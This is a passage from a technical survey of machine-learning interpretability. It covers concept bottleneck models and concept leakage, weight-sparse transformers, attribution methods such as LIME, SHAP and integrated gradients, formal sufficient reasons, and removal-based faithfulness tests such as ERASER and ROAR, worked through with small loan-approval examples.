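The model's design lets the x-ray affect the grade only through the three scores, so recomputing *f* with a changed score gives the exact effect of that change on the grade. When *f* is a weighted sum, the reader can calculate that effect by hand. In Koh and colleagues' x-ray model, *f* was a small neural network, so finding the effect required running it. Correcting a score shows what the model would predict without a bone spur, not what removing a spur would do to a knee.

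Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. Independent training teaches *f* from the true concept labels, while sequential training teaches it from the scores that *g* predicts. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

(error in the output) + *λ* × (error in the concepts)

where a larger *λ* puts more weight on getting the concepts right.

On the x-rays, the bottleneck models were at least as accurate as a standard network. The typical error in the grade was 0.42 for joint and sequential training and 0.44 for independent training and the standard network. When the researchers replaced two of the ten predicted concepts with the radiologists' values, the error fell to about 0.3. In a second task, identifying 200 bird species from 112 attributes such as wing colour, the standard network was wrong on 17.5% of photographs, the joint model on 19.9%, and the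 sequential and independent models on about 24%. But when each species appeared against a new kind of background, the joint model was wrong 48% of the time and the standard network 63%, probably because attributes shared by many species are less tied to any one background.

The main practical difficulty is labelling the training examples with concepts, which for x-rays takes a radiologist's time. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes "label-free" versions in which a language model proposes the concepts and CLIP, a model that matches images with text, scores them. These versions avoid manual labelling, but their concept scores are only as reliable as CLIP.

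### Concept leakage

The equations don't force a score called "bone spur" to represent only bone spurs. Suppose the knee model scores spurs at 0.8 in x-rays from one hospital and 0.9 in those from another, where patients tend to have worse arthritis. The second part of the model can then use the hospital to predict the grade, even though the hospital is not one of the concepts. This problem, called concept leakage, also undermines corrections. Setting both scores to 1 makes the concept more accurate but removes the information about the hospital, so the predicted grade may become less accurate. Koh and colleagues saw a similar result when they gave the concepts too little weight in joint training. Replacing the predicted scores with the true values slightly increased the error.

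*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated leakage with two concepts whose true values were useless for the task. The task was to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and the concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true answer to both was always no. A predictor using these true values would be right half the time, by guessing, but one using the model's concept scores was right 69% of the time. This happened even though the part of the model that produced the scores had learned the concepts without any information about the task. The scores measured how much each digit resembled a 4 or a 5, which differed between odd and even digits.

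Their second experiment shows how a model can encode a missing concept in its scores for other concepts. The label was positive if at least two of three independent yes-or-no concepts were true. Someone who knows only two of the concepts can be certain of the label when those two agree but has to guess when they differ, so the best possible AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) is 0.875. A jointly trained bottleneck with only two concepts reached 0.999. Its two scores must have carried information about the third concept, and each predicted it with an AUC of about 0.75.

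Mahinpei and colleagues tried to stop leakage by adding an unlabelled slot for the missing concept, but the slot did not reliably learn that concept, and leakage continued. Making the concepts uncorrelated did not eliminate leakage either. Rounding each score to yes or no removes the simplest way for extra information to leak, but a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts still captured a surprising amount about the images.

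Leakage is also hard to measure. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) warns that accurate concepts can still leak, and tests for this by checking whether the predicted concepts reveal more about the label than the true ones do. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information that the scores *ĉ* add about the label *y* once the yes-or-no values *c* are known:

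leakage = *H*(*y* | *c*) − *H*(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*)

*H* measures uncertainty. In the digit experiment, the true concepts leave one bit of uncertainty about whether a digit is odd or even, and leakage is the amount by which the scores reduce that uncertainty. This definition gives zero for any model that rounds its scores, so it misses information that can leak through yes-or-no concepts.

A model can also have low leakage because its concepts are not used to produce its output, in which case they do not explain it. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage in four designs as how much more each predicted concept revealed about the label than the concept's true value did. Leakage was 0.052 for a standard bottleneck and 0.098 for a design that represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of one. It was lowest, at 0.002, for a design that predicts the label from the image and not from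 its concepts.

Leakage also complicates the accuracy figures. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, report that training the second part on predicted scores improves the output but corrupts the concepts and makes corrections less useful. Some of the joint bird model's advantage over independent training may therefore come from leakage, in which case 24% is a better estimate than 19.9% of the error rate when the model uses only the named attributes. Ordinary training requires each internal value to predict its concept. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes also requiring the concept to predict the internal value, which discourages the value from holding anything else.

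Margeloiu, Ashman and Bhatt (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, raise a separate doubt about whether the concept scores depend on the right parts of the image. They used explainers to trace the scores back to the input and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful there. This evidence is weaker than the leakage experiments because the explainers may themselves be unfaithful.

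### Language models with concept bottlenecks

Language models are harder to constrain, because no list of concepts covers everything a text might be about. Gao, Meng and colleagues group attempts to make them interpretable under five design principles: using operations that people can read, aligning internal variables with human concepts, separating different kinds of information, routing inputs through specialised modules, and making connections or activations sparse. They count a design as intrinsically interpretable if its interpretable components lie on the path to the output, so that changing them changes the output. A design can meet this criterion even if a component's label is inaccurate or other parts of the model also affect the output. Their classification also includes hybrid designs, in which some information bypasses the concepts.

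Text classification needs only a limited set of concepts, and *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) describes several models that take their list of concepts from a language model. The adapters themselves learn unnamed concepts at several layers, so they need no list, but someone must then work out what each concept means. Models that generate text usually need a second channel for information the named concepts leave out. CB-LLM, one of the hybrids in Gao, Meng and colleagues' survey, trains this channel to contain no information about the named concepts.

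The largest example is Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how they labelled over a trillion tokens of text with more than 33,000 concepts and trained the model on them. Just before the model chooses a token, a concept module splits its final list of activations, *h*, into three parts:

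*h* = *k̂* + *û* + *ε*

The first part comes from named concepts, the second from unnamed ones, and *ε* is the remainder. Because the last step of the model is linear, each candidate token's score splits into the same three parts. For example, a score of 6 for "goal" might be the sum of 3 from named concepts, 2 from unnamed concepts and 1 from the remainder.

This sum is always exact, but that alone is weak evidence for the explanation, because *ε* is defined as the remainder and the parts would add up even if the concept labels were random. The explanation's value depends on how much of the score comes from named concepts and whether their names are right. To encourage both, Madsen and colleagues randomly removed the remainder during training and sometimes replaced predicted concepts with the true labels. They also treat accurate labelling as a separate requirement that the sum cannot guarantee.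 In their example, a concept called "sports" also carries information about gender. The reported contribution of that variable is correct, but its name describes it incompletely. The layers that compute the concepts also remain opaque.

Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. Because those models also differ from Steerling-8B in other ways, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the concept module to isolate its effect. The module reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow over a thousandfold range of computing power. If this holds at larger sizes, incomplete or inaccurate concept labels will be a stronger objection to such designs than lost capability.

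Researchers often demonstrate that such variables work by amplifying a concept to steer the text. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) tests 100 concepts, such as "religion" and "war", in models with 1.3 billion parameters, and a language model judges whether the text moved toward the concept and stayed fluent. Success shows that the variable can influence the output, but not how much it contributes to unsteered text.

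### Weight-sparse transformers

Another approach simplifies the connections between neurons instead of fixing the concepts in advance. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the models' weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A zero weight is a connection with no effect, so each neuron has few connections left to trace.

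The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit (a set of neurons, channels and connections) that could still do it when they fixed everything else in the model at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

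The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another registers its kind, and a later component copies that information to the end of the string. In another task, the model has to close either a simple list with one bracket or a nested list with two. Its circuit estimates the depth of nesting by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, which is better evidence for the explanation than its fit to the cases that suggested it. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

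Even in sparse models, people still had to find and interpret the circuits, which took about one researcher-day per circuit. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues also caution that fixing activations at their average is an imperfect test of faithfulness. Some of the work of finding and interpreting circuits may become easier to automate. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models.

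The larger obstacle is computing power. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao, Rajaram and colleagues had not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They consider it infeasible to build frontier models this way. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the activations of the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change across the bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. In this arrangement, people use the ordinary model and the sparse model serves to explain it, so researchers need separate evidence that the two match.

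## Building guarantees into explainers for existing models

Many people who need explanations cannot redesign the model. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, observe that insurers and lenders usually lack the expertise to develop competitive interpretable models, so they use off-the-shelf models instead. Their explanations have to come from a separate explainer. Its designer cannot change the model but can prove that every explanation will have a certain property, such as scores that add up to the output, though that property often guarantees less than users suppose.

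Two very small models make this easy to check. Each takes as input whether a loan applicant has a steady job and whether they have a guarantor. The AND model approves the loan (outputs 1) only if both are true, and the OR model approves it if at least one is.

| Facts that are true | AND model | OR model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Job only | 0 | 1 |
| Guarantor only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

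Suppose an applicant has both a job and a guarantor, so both models approve the loan. Faithful explanations of the two decisions should differ, because losing the guarantor would reverse one decision but not the other.

### LIME's local surrogate

LIME explains an output through a surrogate, the simple model that it fits around the input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure:

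1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a review or patches of a photograph.
2. Make many altered versions by removing random parts, and run the model on each.
3. Give each version a weight, *π* = exp(−*D*²/*σ*²), where *D* is its distance from the original and *σ* sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. Fit a weighted sum of a few parts to the model's outputs. The weights in this sum are the explanation.

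The fit minimises the surrogate's error on the altered versions:

*L* = Σ *π*(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

Here *f* is the model, *g* is the surrogate and *z* is an altered version. *L* is LIME's fidelity score, and lower is better. A score of zero means the surrogate matched the model on every version tried.

The loan applicant has only four versions, which are the rows of the table. Suppose *σ* is set so that a version's weight halves with each missing fact, from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25. The best fit then gives each fact a weight of 2/3 for the AND model and 1/3 for the OR model, with *L* = 0.11 for both. The facts' weights differ between the models only because of the choice of *σ*. If all four versions count equally, each fact's weight is 1/2 for both models. If only the closest versions count, the facts' weights approach 1 for AND and 0 for OR. A LIME explanation therefore needs to include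 *σ*.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers that used at most ten known words per review, and it recovered over 90% of those words on average. In another test, they trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which all of the wolves and none of the huskies stood in snow. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 12 of 27 students named snow as a possible cue, and 25 did afterward.

These results are encouraging, but the models' behaviour was simple or deliberately flawed. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no weighted sum that is faithful to it. The choice of parts can also rule out the right explanation. For example, if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", removing patches will not reveal that it relies on colour. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users an estimate of the surrogate's fidelity, which would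 expose a poor fit. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the random sampling makes the explanation uncertain.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Applied to a model, it gives feature *i* the score

*φ*ᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum covers every set *S* of the other features, *n* is the number of features, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the features in *S* are present. The formula gives the average change in the output when *i* is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the features one at a time.

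Two facts can be added in two orders. The baseline, the input that stands for "nothing present", is the case where neither fact is true. In the AND model, the job adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its average is 1/2. In the OR model, it adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its average is again 1/2. The guarantor also scores 1/2 in both models, so two different rules get identical explanations.

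This is not a mistake in the calculation. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a widely used explainer based on Shapley values, and justified it by three axioms:

- **Local accuracy:** the scores and a base value add up to the model's output.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the input scores zero.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much in every combination, its score does not fall.

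They showed that Shapley values are the only additive attribution that satisfies all three. Both explanations of the loan decision satisfy local accuracy, since 0 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. LIME's usual weights do not guarantee local accuracy. In the example above, its surrogate for the AND model predicts 0.89 for the applicant instead of 1. Lundberg and Lee derived a different weighting that makes LIME's regression return Shapley values.

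*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that this uniqueness holds only for a fixed *v*, which the axioms do not determine. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so the explainer has to supply an output for that case. SHAP uses the model's average output over inputs that share the known features. Suppose that half of all applicants have a job and half have a guarantor, independently. The AND model's average output is then 0.25 and each fact scores 0.375, while the OR model's average output is 0.75 and each fact scores 0.125. These scores satisfy the same axioms but differ between the two models. The earlier tie came from the choice of baseline, so the explanation must report which baseline it uses.

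Exact calculation requires *v* for every combination of features, over a million for 20 features, so explainers usually estimate the scores from a sample.

### Integrated gradients

A neural network's gradient is the rate at which its output changes as each input changes slightly. Computing it takes little compute, but it can miss an important feature. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output is 1 only because of *x*.

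Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline *x*′ to the input *x*:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ at *x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′)] d*α*

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half, so it averages 0.5. The score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change in the output. The scores always add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline, a property called completeness. The method needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations, far fewer than the number of calculations needed for exact Shapley values for an image.

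Sundararajan and colleagues based their argument on axioms because removal tests could not distinguish a bad attribution from a model's odd reaction to an unnatural image. One of their axioms, implementation invariance, requires two networks to receive identical attributions if they give the same outputs on all inputs. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that attributions satisfying this axiom must ignore how a network computes its function, a limit they share with LIME.

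Integrated gradients cannot distinguish the two loan models either. As smooth functions, AND is *x*₁*x*₂ and OR is *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₁*x*₂. Along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the gradient for each fact rises from 0 to 1 for AND and falls from 1 to 0 for OR, so every score is again 1/2.

### Disagreement between explainers

Methods with similar axioms can still give contradictory explanations. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients give the first number all the credit, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from baseline to input. Shapley values give each number half, because raising either one alone from 0 leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective".

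*The Future of Human-Centric Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not Post-Hoc Explanations* points to systematic disagreement of this kind when researchers run several explainers on the same cases, and argues for networks that are interpretable by design. The explainers may measure different things, so disagreement does not prove that any of them is wrong. But most applications use only one explainer, so their users never learn that another would have highlighted a different feature. A company could also choose the explainer that makes its model look best.

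### What attributions cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that inferring from a positive score that increasing the feature would increase the output can be no better than guessing, although people often make this inference. Suppose a model has one feature, and its output is 0.2 at the baseline and 0.6 for the applicant. Completeness requires the score to be 0.4, whether the output is still rising at the applicant's value or has passed a peak and is falling. A score of zero is equally unreliable, because the output may have risen and then returned to its baseline level.

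The theorem extends this to any number of features. It covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear here means that when features do not interact, each one's score depends only on its own contribution. For any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both, because its behaviour farther away can make up the difference. The score alone therefore cannot guarantee a better trade-off between false alarms and misses than random guessing. The proof assumes that the model could be any function in a rich class, such as the class of ordinary neural networks, and that the baseline reaches beyond the neighbourhood of the input.

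Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a worst-case theorem does not show that attributions fail on the models people train. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, though not on images. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers relied on this kind of inference, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

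A dishonest developer can also exploit how explainers collect evidence. LIME and SHAP run the model on artificial inputs, many of them unlike any real case. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built biased classifiers that behaved differently on real and artificial inputs, so that the explanations hid the bias. Shapley values for such a model can still satisfy all three axioms, because the axioms do not require the artificial inputs to be realistic. *SHLIME* (2025) looks for a defence against this attack, using Slack and colleagues' results on recidivism data as a reference point.

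### Formal sufficient reasons

Instead of scoring features, an explainer can prove that some of them force the output. A sufficient reason is a set of features *S* such that, if they keep their values, the output stays the same whatever values the others take:

*f*(*x* on *S*, *z* elsewhere) = *f*(*x*) for every possible *z*

For the applicant with a job and a guarantor, the AND model's only useful sufficient reason is both facts together, because neither fact alone guarantees approval. The OR model has two, the job alone and the guarantor alone. Sufficient reasons therefore distinguish the two rules without our having to choose a baseline.

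The set of all features is always sufficient, so explainers look for small sets. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) distinguishes two kinds. A subset-minimal reason is a sufficient set from which no features can be dropped without losing sufficiency, and a smallest reason is a sufficient set with the fewest features. Suppose a model approves anyone who has savings, or who has both a job and a guarantor. An applicant with all three has two subset-minimal reasons, "savings" and "job and guarantor", but only "savings" is a smallest reason.

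To find a subset-minimal reason, *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses a verifier, a program that tries to prove a statement about a network for every input in a given range:

1. Start with every feature fixed at its actual value.
2. Release one feature and ask the verifier whether any values of the released features can change the output.
3. If none can, leave the feature free; otherwise, fix it again.
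4. Repeat until every feature has had its turn.

The order in which features are released can change the explanation. In the savings example, releasing savings first gives "job and guarantor", while releasing the job first gives "savings".

The guarantee covers the predicted class but not the model's confidence, as *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out. In the earlier loan example, an income of £35,000 was a sufficient reason for refusal, yet the postcode still moved the score by ten points. The reason may also include most of the input, because the proof must cover even unrealistic combinations of the other features. Bassan and colleagues describe a looser guarantee, in which the output must stay the same only with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

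### Scaling proofs to larger networks

Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for a decision tree, so no known algorithm is fast in every case, and it is harder still for neural networks. Bassan and colleagues found an exception for global reasons, which describe a model's behaviour across a whole dataset instead of a single output. An algorithm can find a subset-minimal global reason in polynomial time, even for a neural network, if the reason is probabilistic and the dataset is fixed. This helps an auditor who wants to know which features a model needs in general, but it does not explain why a particular applicant was refused.

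Recent methods for explaining single outputs speed up the proofs and guarantee the output only against small changes to the features left out of the explanation. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) bounds the combined effect that many pixels could have on the output, so it can remove whole batches from the explanation at once. For one traffic-sign network, its explanations averaged 322 features and took 7 seconds, compared with 338 features and 185 seconds for the previous best method. On a deeper network that classifies small colour photographs, exact methods ran out of time or memory. FAME's main search took about 32 minutes per image, and on average more than half of the 1,024 pixels remained in the explanation. The proof covered changes of at most 2 parts in 255 to each colour value.

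Verifiers often run out of time before determining whether a pixel matters, and standard methods then keep that pixel in the explanation. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, instead report three groups: pixels the verifier proved irrelevant, pixels for which it found a change that alters the output, and pixels it could not resolve. They tested a network with 230,000 nonlinear units on three 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. The standard method took about four hours per image and returned 452 pixels, none with a confirmed effect. Their method took 74 minutes and returned 457, of which 207 had a confirmed effect and 249 were unresolved.

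Separating the unresolved pixels makes the explanation faster to produce and clearer about what remains undecided. But this network had about 17 million weights, roughly 0.2% as many as Steerling-8B, and its developers trained it specifically to resist small changes. These results do not yet offer a way to prove such claims about a large language model.

### Faithful answers to narrow questions

Defenders of explainers reply that an explanation of an opaque model can be faithful if it answers a narrow question and states that question. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend defining the task first and then querying the model directly. For example, to find out whether an x-ray classifier depends on a watermark, an assessor can make many random changes to the watermark's pixels and report a dependence if any change moves the output by more than a set amount. This test never produces false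 positives. For ten pixels, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of dependences as they define them, if the output cannot change faster than a known rate. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features tested together.

An explainer's guarantee is useful when it matches what the user needs to know. Shapley values divide the gap between an applicant's score and the average score among several factors, so a bank that wants this breakdown can use them. But if an applicant asks whether a guarantor would help, the bank needs to rerun the model with one added. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues also see a role for explainers when someone will check the result independently, as when chemists test a drug hypothesis in the laboratory.

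Rudin's objection to explaining opaque models still applies when nobody makes such a check and the reader mistakes the narrow answer for a broad one. The AND model approves an applicant with a guarantor only if the applicant also has a job, while the OR model approves anyone with a guarantor. An applicant whose refusal letter lists "guarantor: 0.5" could wrongly conclude that a guarantor is worth half an approval.

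## Checking feature attributions by removing inputs

If an attribution is right about which words mattered most, removing those words should change the output more than removing others. Researchers can check this without knowing how the explainer computed its scores:

1. Run the model on the full input and record its confidence in the class it predicts.
2. Rank the parts of the input by their attribution scores.
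3. Remove the highest-ranked parts, run the model again and record how far its confidence falls.
4. Repeat with larger and smaller shares of the input.
5. Remove the same number of parts at random and compare the results.

The comparison with random deletions is necessary because deleting words often lowers the model's confidence regardless of which words are deleted. The number of words removed must also match. Sun fixes the number of tokens removed when comparing single-word explanations with phrase explanations, so that phrases do not seem more important just because removing them deletes more text.

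Checking whether the scores add up to the change in output cannot replace this procedure. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that any method that satisfies completeness, such as SHAP or integrated gradients, passes this check trivially.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, define two measures for a rationale *r* taken from an input *x*:

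comprehensiveness = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*r* alone)

Here *p* is the model's confidence in the class it predicted from the full input. Suppose a model is 0.90 confident that a review is positive. Its confidence is 0.30 without the rationale and 0.85 with the rationale alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model relied on those words. Low sufficiency is also good, despite the name, because the rationale alone preserves nearly all of the model's confidence.

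The two loan models from the previous section show why both measures are useful. In this example, the applicant has a job and a guarantor, and the rationale is "job". The AND model rejects the applicant if the job is removed or if only the job is kept, so both measures equal 1, which means the job was necessary but not enough. The OR model still approves the applicant in both cases, so both measures equal 0, which means the job was enough but not necessary.

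An attribution ranks every word and does not pick out a fixed rationale, so DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and average the results. If confidence falls by 0.02, 0.10, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.68, the average comprehensiveness is 0.30. Their results for two of the datasets were:

| Method | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | Film reviews: sufficiency | Fact-checking: comprehensiveness | Fact-checking: sufficiency |
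|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.136 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| Random scores | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.034 | 0.122 |

LIME did best on both. On fact-checking, attention weights were hardly better than random scores. On the film reviews, attention agreed better than LIME with the words that people had marked as evidence, so ranking the methods by plausibility would have put attention ahead of LIME.

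### Unfamiliar inputs and redundant evidence

When part of an input is removed, a model's confidence may fall because the model was using that part, or only because the altered input is unlike its training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large the second effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, which cut an image classifier's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information had therefore survived, and most of the first classifier's drop in accuracy came from the unfamiliarity of the altered images.

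This effect can make a useless attribution look good. Hooker and colleagues tested the worst possible ranking on an artificial dataset in which only four of the 16 features carried any information. The ranking put the 12 useless features first, yet removing features in that order quickly lowered the original model's accuracy, as if the ranking had been right.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) notes that evaluations of text models typically delete words or replace them with a fixed value, and argues that the altered inputs should resemble the training data.

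Redundant evidence can cause the opposite error, making an important feature look irrelevant, like the job in the OR model. Such redundancy is common in ordinary text. In the review "The movie is great. I really liked it.", either sentence is enough to reveal the sentiment. An attribution that correctly points to "great" may score near zero for comprehensiveness because "liked" keeps the model's confidence high after "great" is removed. Low comprehensiveness is therefore weak evidence against a rationale unless the evaluator has also removed the likely substitutes.

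### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) to deal with unfamiliar inputs. It has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the highest-scoring share of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test set and compare it with the result for random pixels.

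The new model was trained on images with missing pixels, so a fall in accuracy should mean the removed pixels held useful information. On the artificial dataset, ROAR identified the worst ranking because accuracy stayed level until removal reached the informative features.

On three photograph datasets, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a version of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network) all did worse than choosing pixels at random, and no better than an edge-detection filter that doesn't use the model. Two methods did far better than random. Both compute the gradient on many noisy copies of the image, then one averages the squares of these gradients and the other takes their variance.

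ROAR has problems of its own. It takes a lot of computation: Hooker and colleagues had to create 540 altered datasets and train five models on each. It also evaluates new models, which may rely on different features from the original model. Redundant features remain a problem too, because after "great" is removed, the new model can learn to rely on "liked".

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) addresses redundancy by recomputing the attribution after each round of removal and retraining. Once "great" is removed, a faithful attribution should rank "liked" highly, so "liked" is removed next. On a set of hospital records with many redundancies, gradients beat random removal only when the attribution was recomputed this way. Across eight datasets and two kinds of model, no attribution method was consistently best. Integrated gradients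 took about 50 times as much computation as plain gradients and were rarely faithful enough to justify the extra computation.

A deeper objection is that ROAR rewards attributions for finding the features that predict the correct label, which may not be the features the model used. Song, Cha and Seo prove this with a small example in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023). Each input has two random yes-or-no features, and the correct label always equals the first. Suppose half of the models to be explained rely on the first feature and half on the second. A faithful attribution points to the second feature half the time, and removing that feature leaves the label perfectly predictable. An attribution that always points to the first feature therefore gets a better ROAR score, even though it is wrong for half of the models. A model that relies on the second feature is a bad model, but a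 faithful explanation should still identify that feature.

Song and colleagues showed a similar failure on real images. Blurring an attribution map cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. The likely reason is the shape of the removed area. On bird photographs, erasing a random half of the pixels left the retrained model 71% accurate, while erasing a single random rectangle of the same size left it 28% accurate. A method can therefore score better by removing solid patches. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two successful methods seemed to remove whole objects, so some of that success may have come from the shape of the maps.

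### Models trained on masked text

Retraining is unnecessary if the original model can already handle missing words. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, train a model to do this. They fine-tune RoBERTa, a language model that learned by filling in masked words, on a classification task. They leave half of the training examples intact and mask a random share of the words in the rest, from none to all. On 16 datasets, this did not reduce accuracy on intact text.

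Before faithfulness is measured, a statistical test checks that masked inputs are no longer out of distribution for the model. It compares the model's activations on those inputs with its activations on validation examples masked at random. The test can detect out-of-distribution inputs, but passing it doesn't prove that there are none. Faithfulness is then measured by masking the 10% of words with the highest attribution, recomputing the attribution, and repeating until every word is masked. At each stage, the model's accuracy is compared with its accuracy under random masking.

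The resulting score is 0% for an attribution no better than random and 100% for one that immediately brings accuracy down to its level on fully masked text. In classifying the sentiment of single sentences, gradients scored 40% and leave-one-out scored 171%. Leave-one-out masks each word in turn and records the effect. Scores can exceed 100% because removing only the words that favour the predicted class may push the model to the opposite answer. Multiplying the gradient by the input and keeping the sign scored −12%, worse than random.

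The highest score, 187%, went to a search for the masking order that reduces accuracy most. A high score is expected because the search optimises the quantity that the test measures. The search is a good way to find which words the model needs, but its score is not independent evidence that the explanation is faithful in other respects.

The method's main advantage over ROAR is that it tests the model people will use. However, the model must be trained this way, so the method does not help with a model that already exists. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, who built Steerling-8B, include the same requirement in their definition of faithfulness. They count an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of a set of interventions within a stated tolerance and the model was trained on inputs altered in that way.

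### Randomising the model

Another check alters the model instead of the input. An explanation of a trained model should change if the model loses what it has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this in two ways on saliency maps, which are attributions drawn as images. The first test replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after. The second trained a network to memorise shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of one trained on the correct labels.

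The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed substantially in both tests. GradCAM highlights broad regions of an image using one of the network's last layers. The maps from guided backpropagation barely changed when the weights became random. They closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which explains why they could look convincing while depending so little on the model. With integrated gradients, an outline of the bird in one photograph remained visible after much of the network was random, but the pattern of positive and negative scores had almost no correlation with the original.

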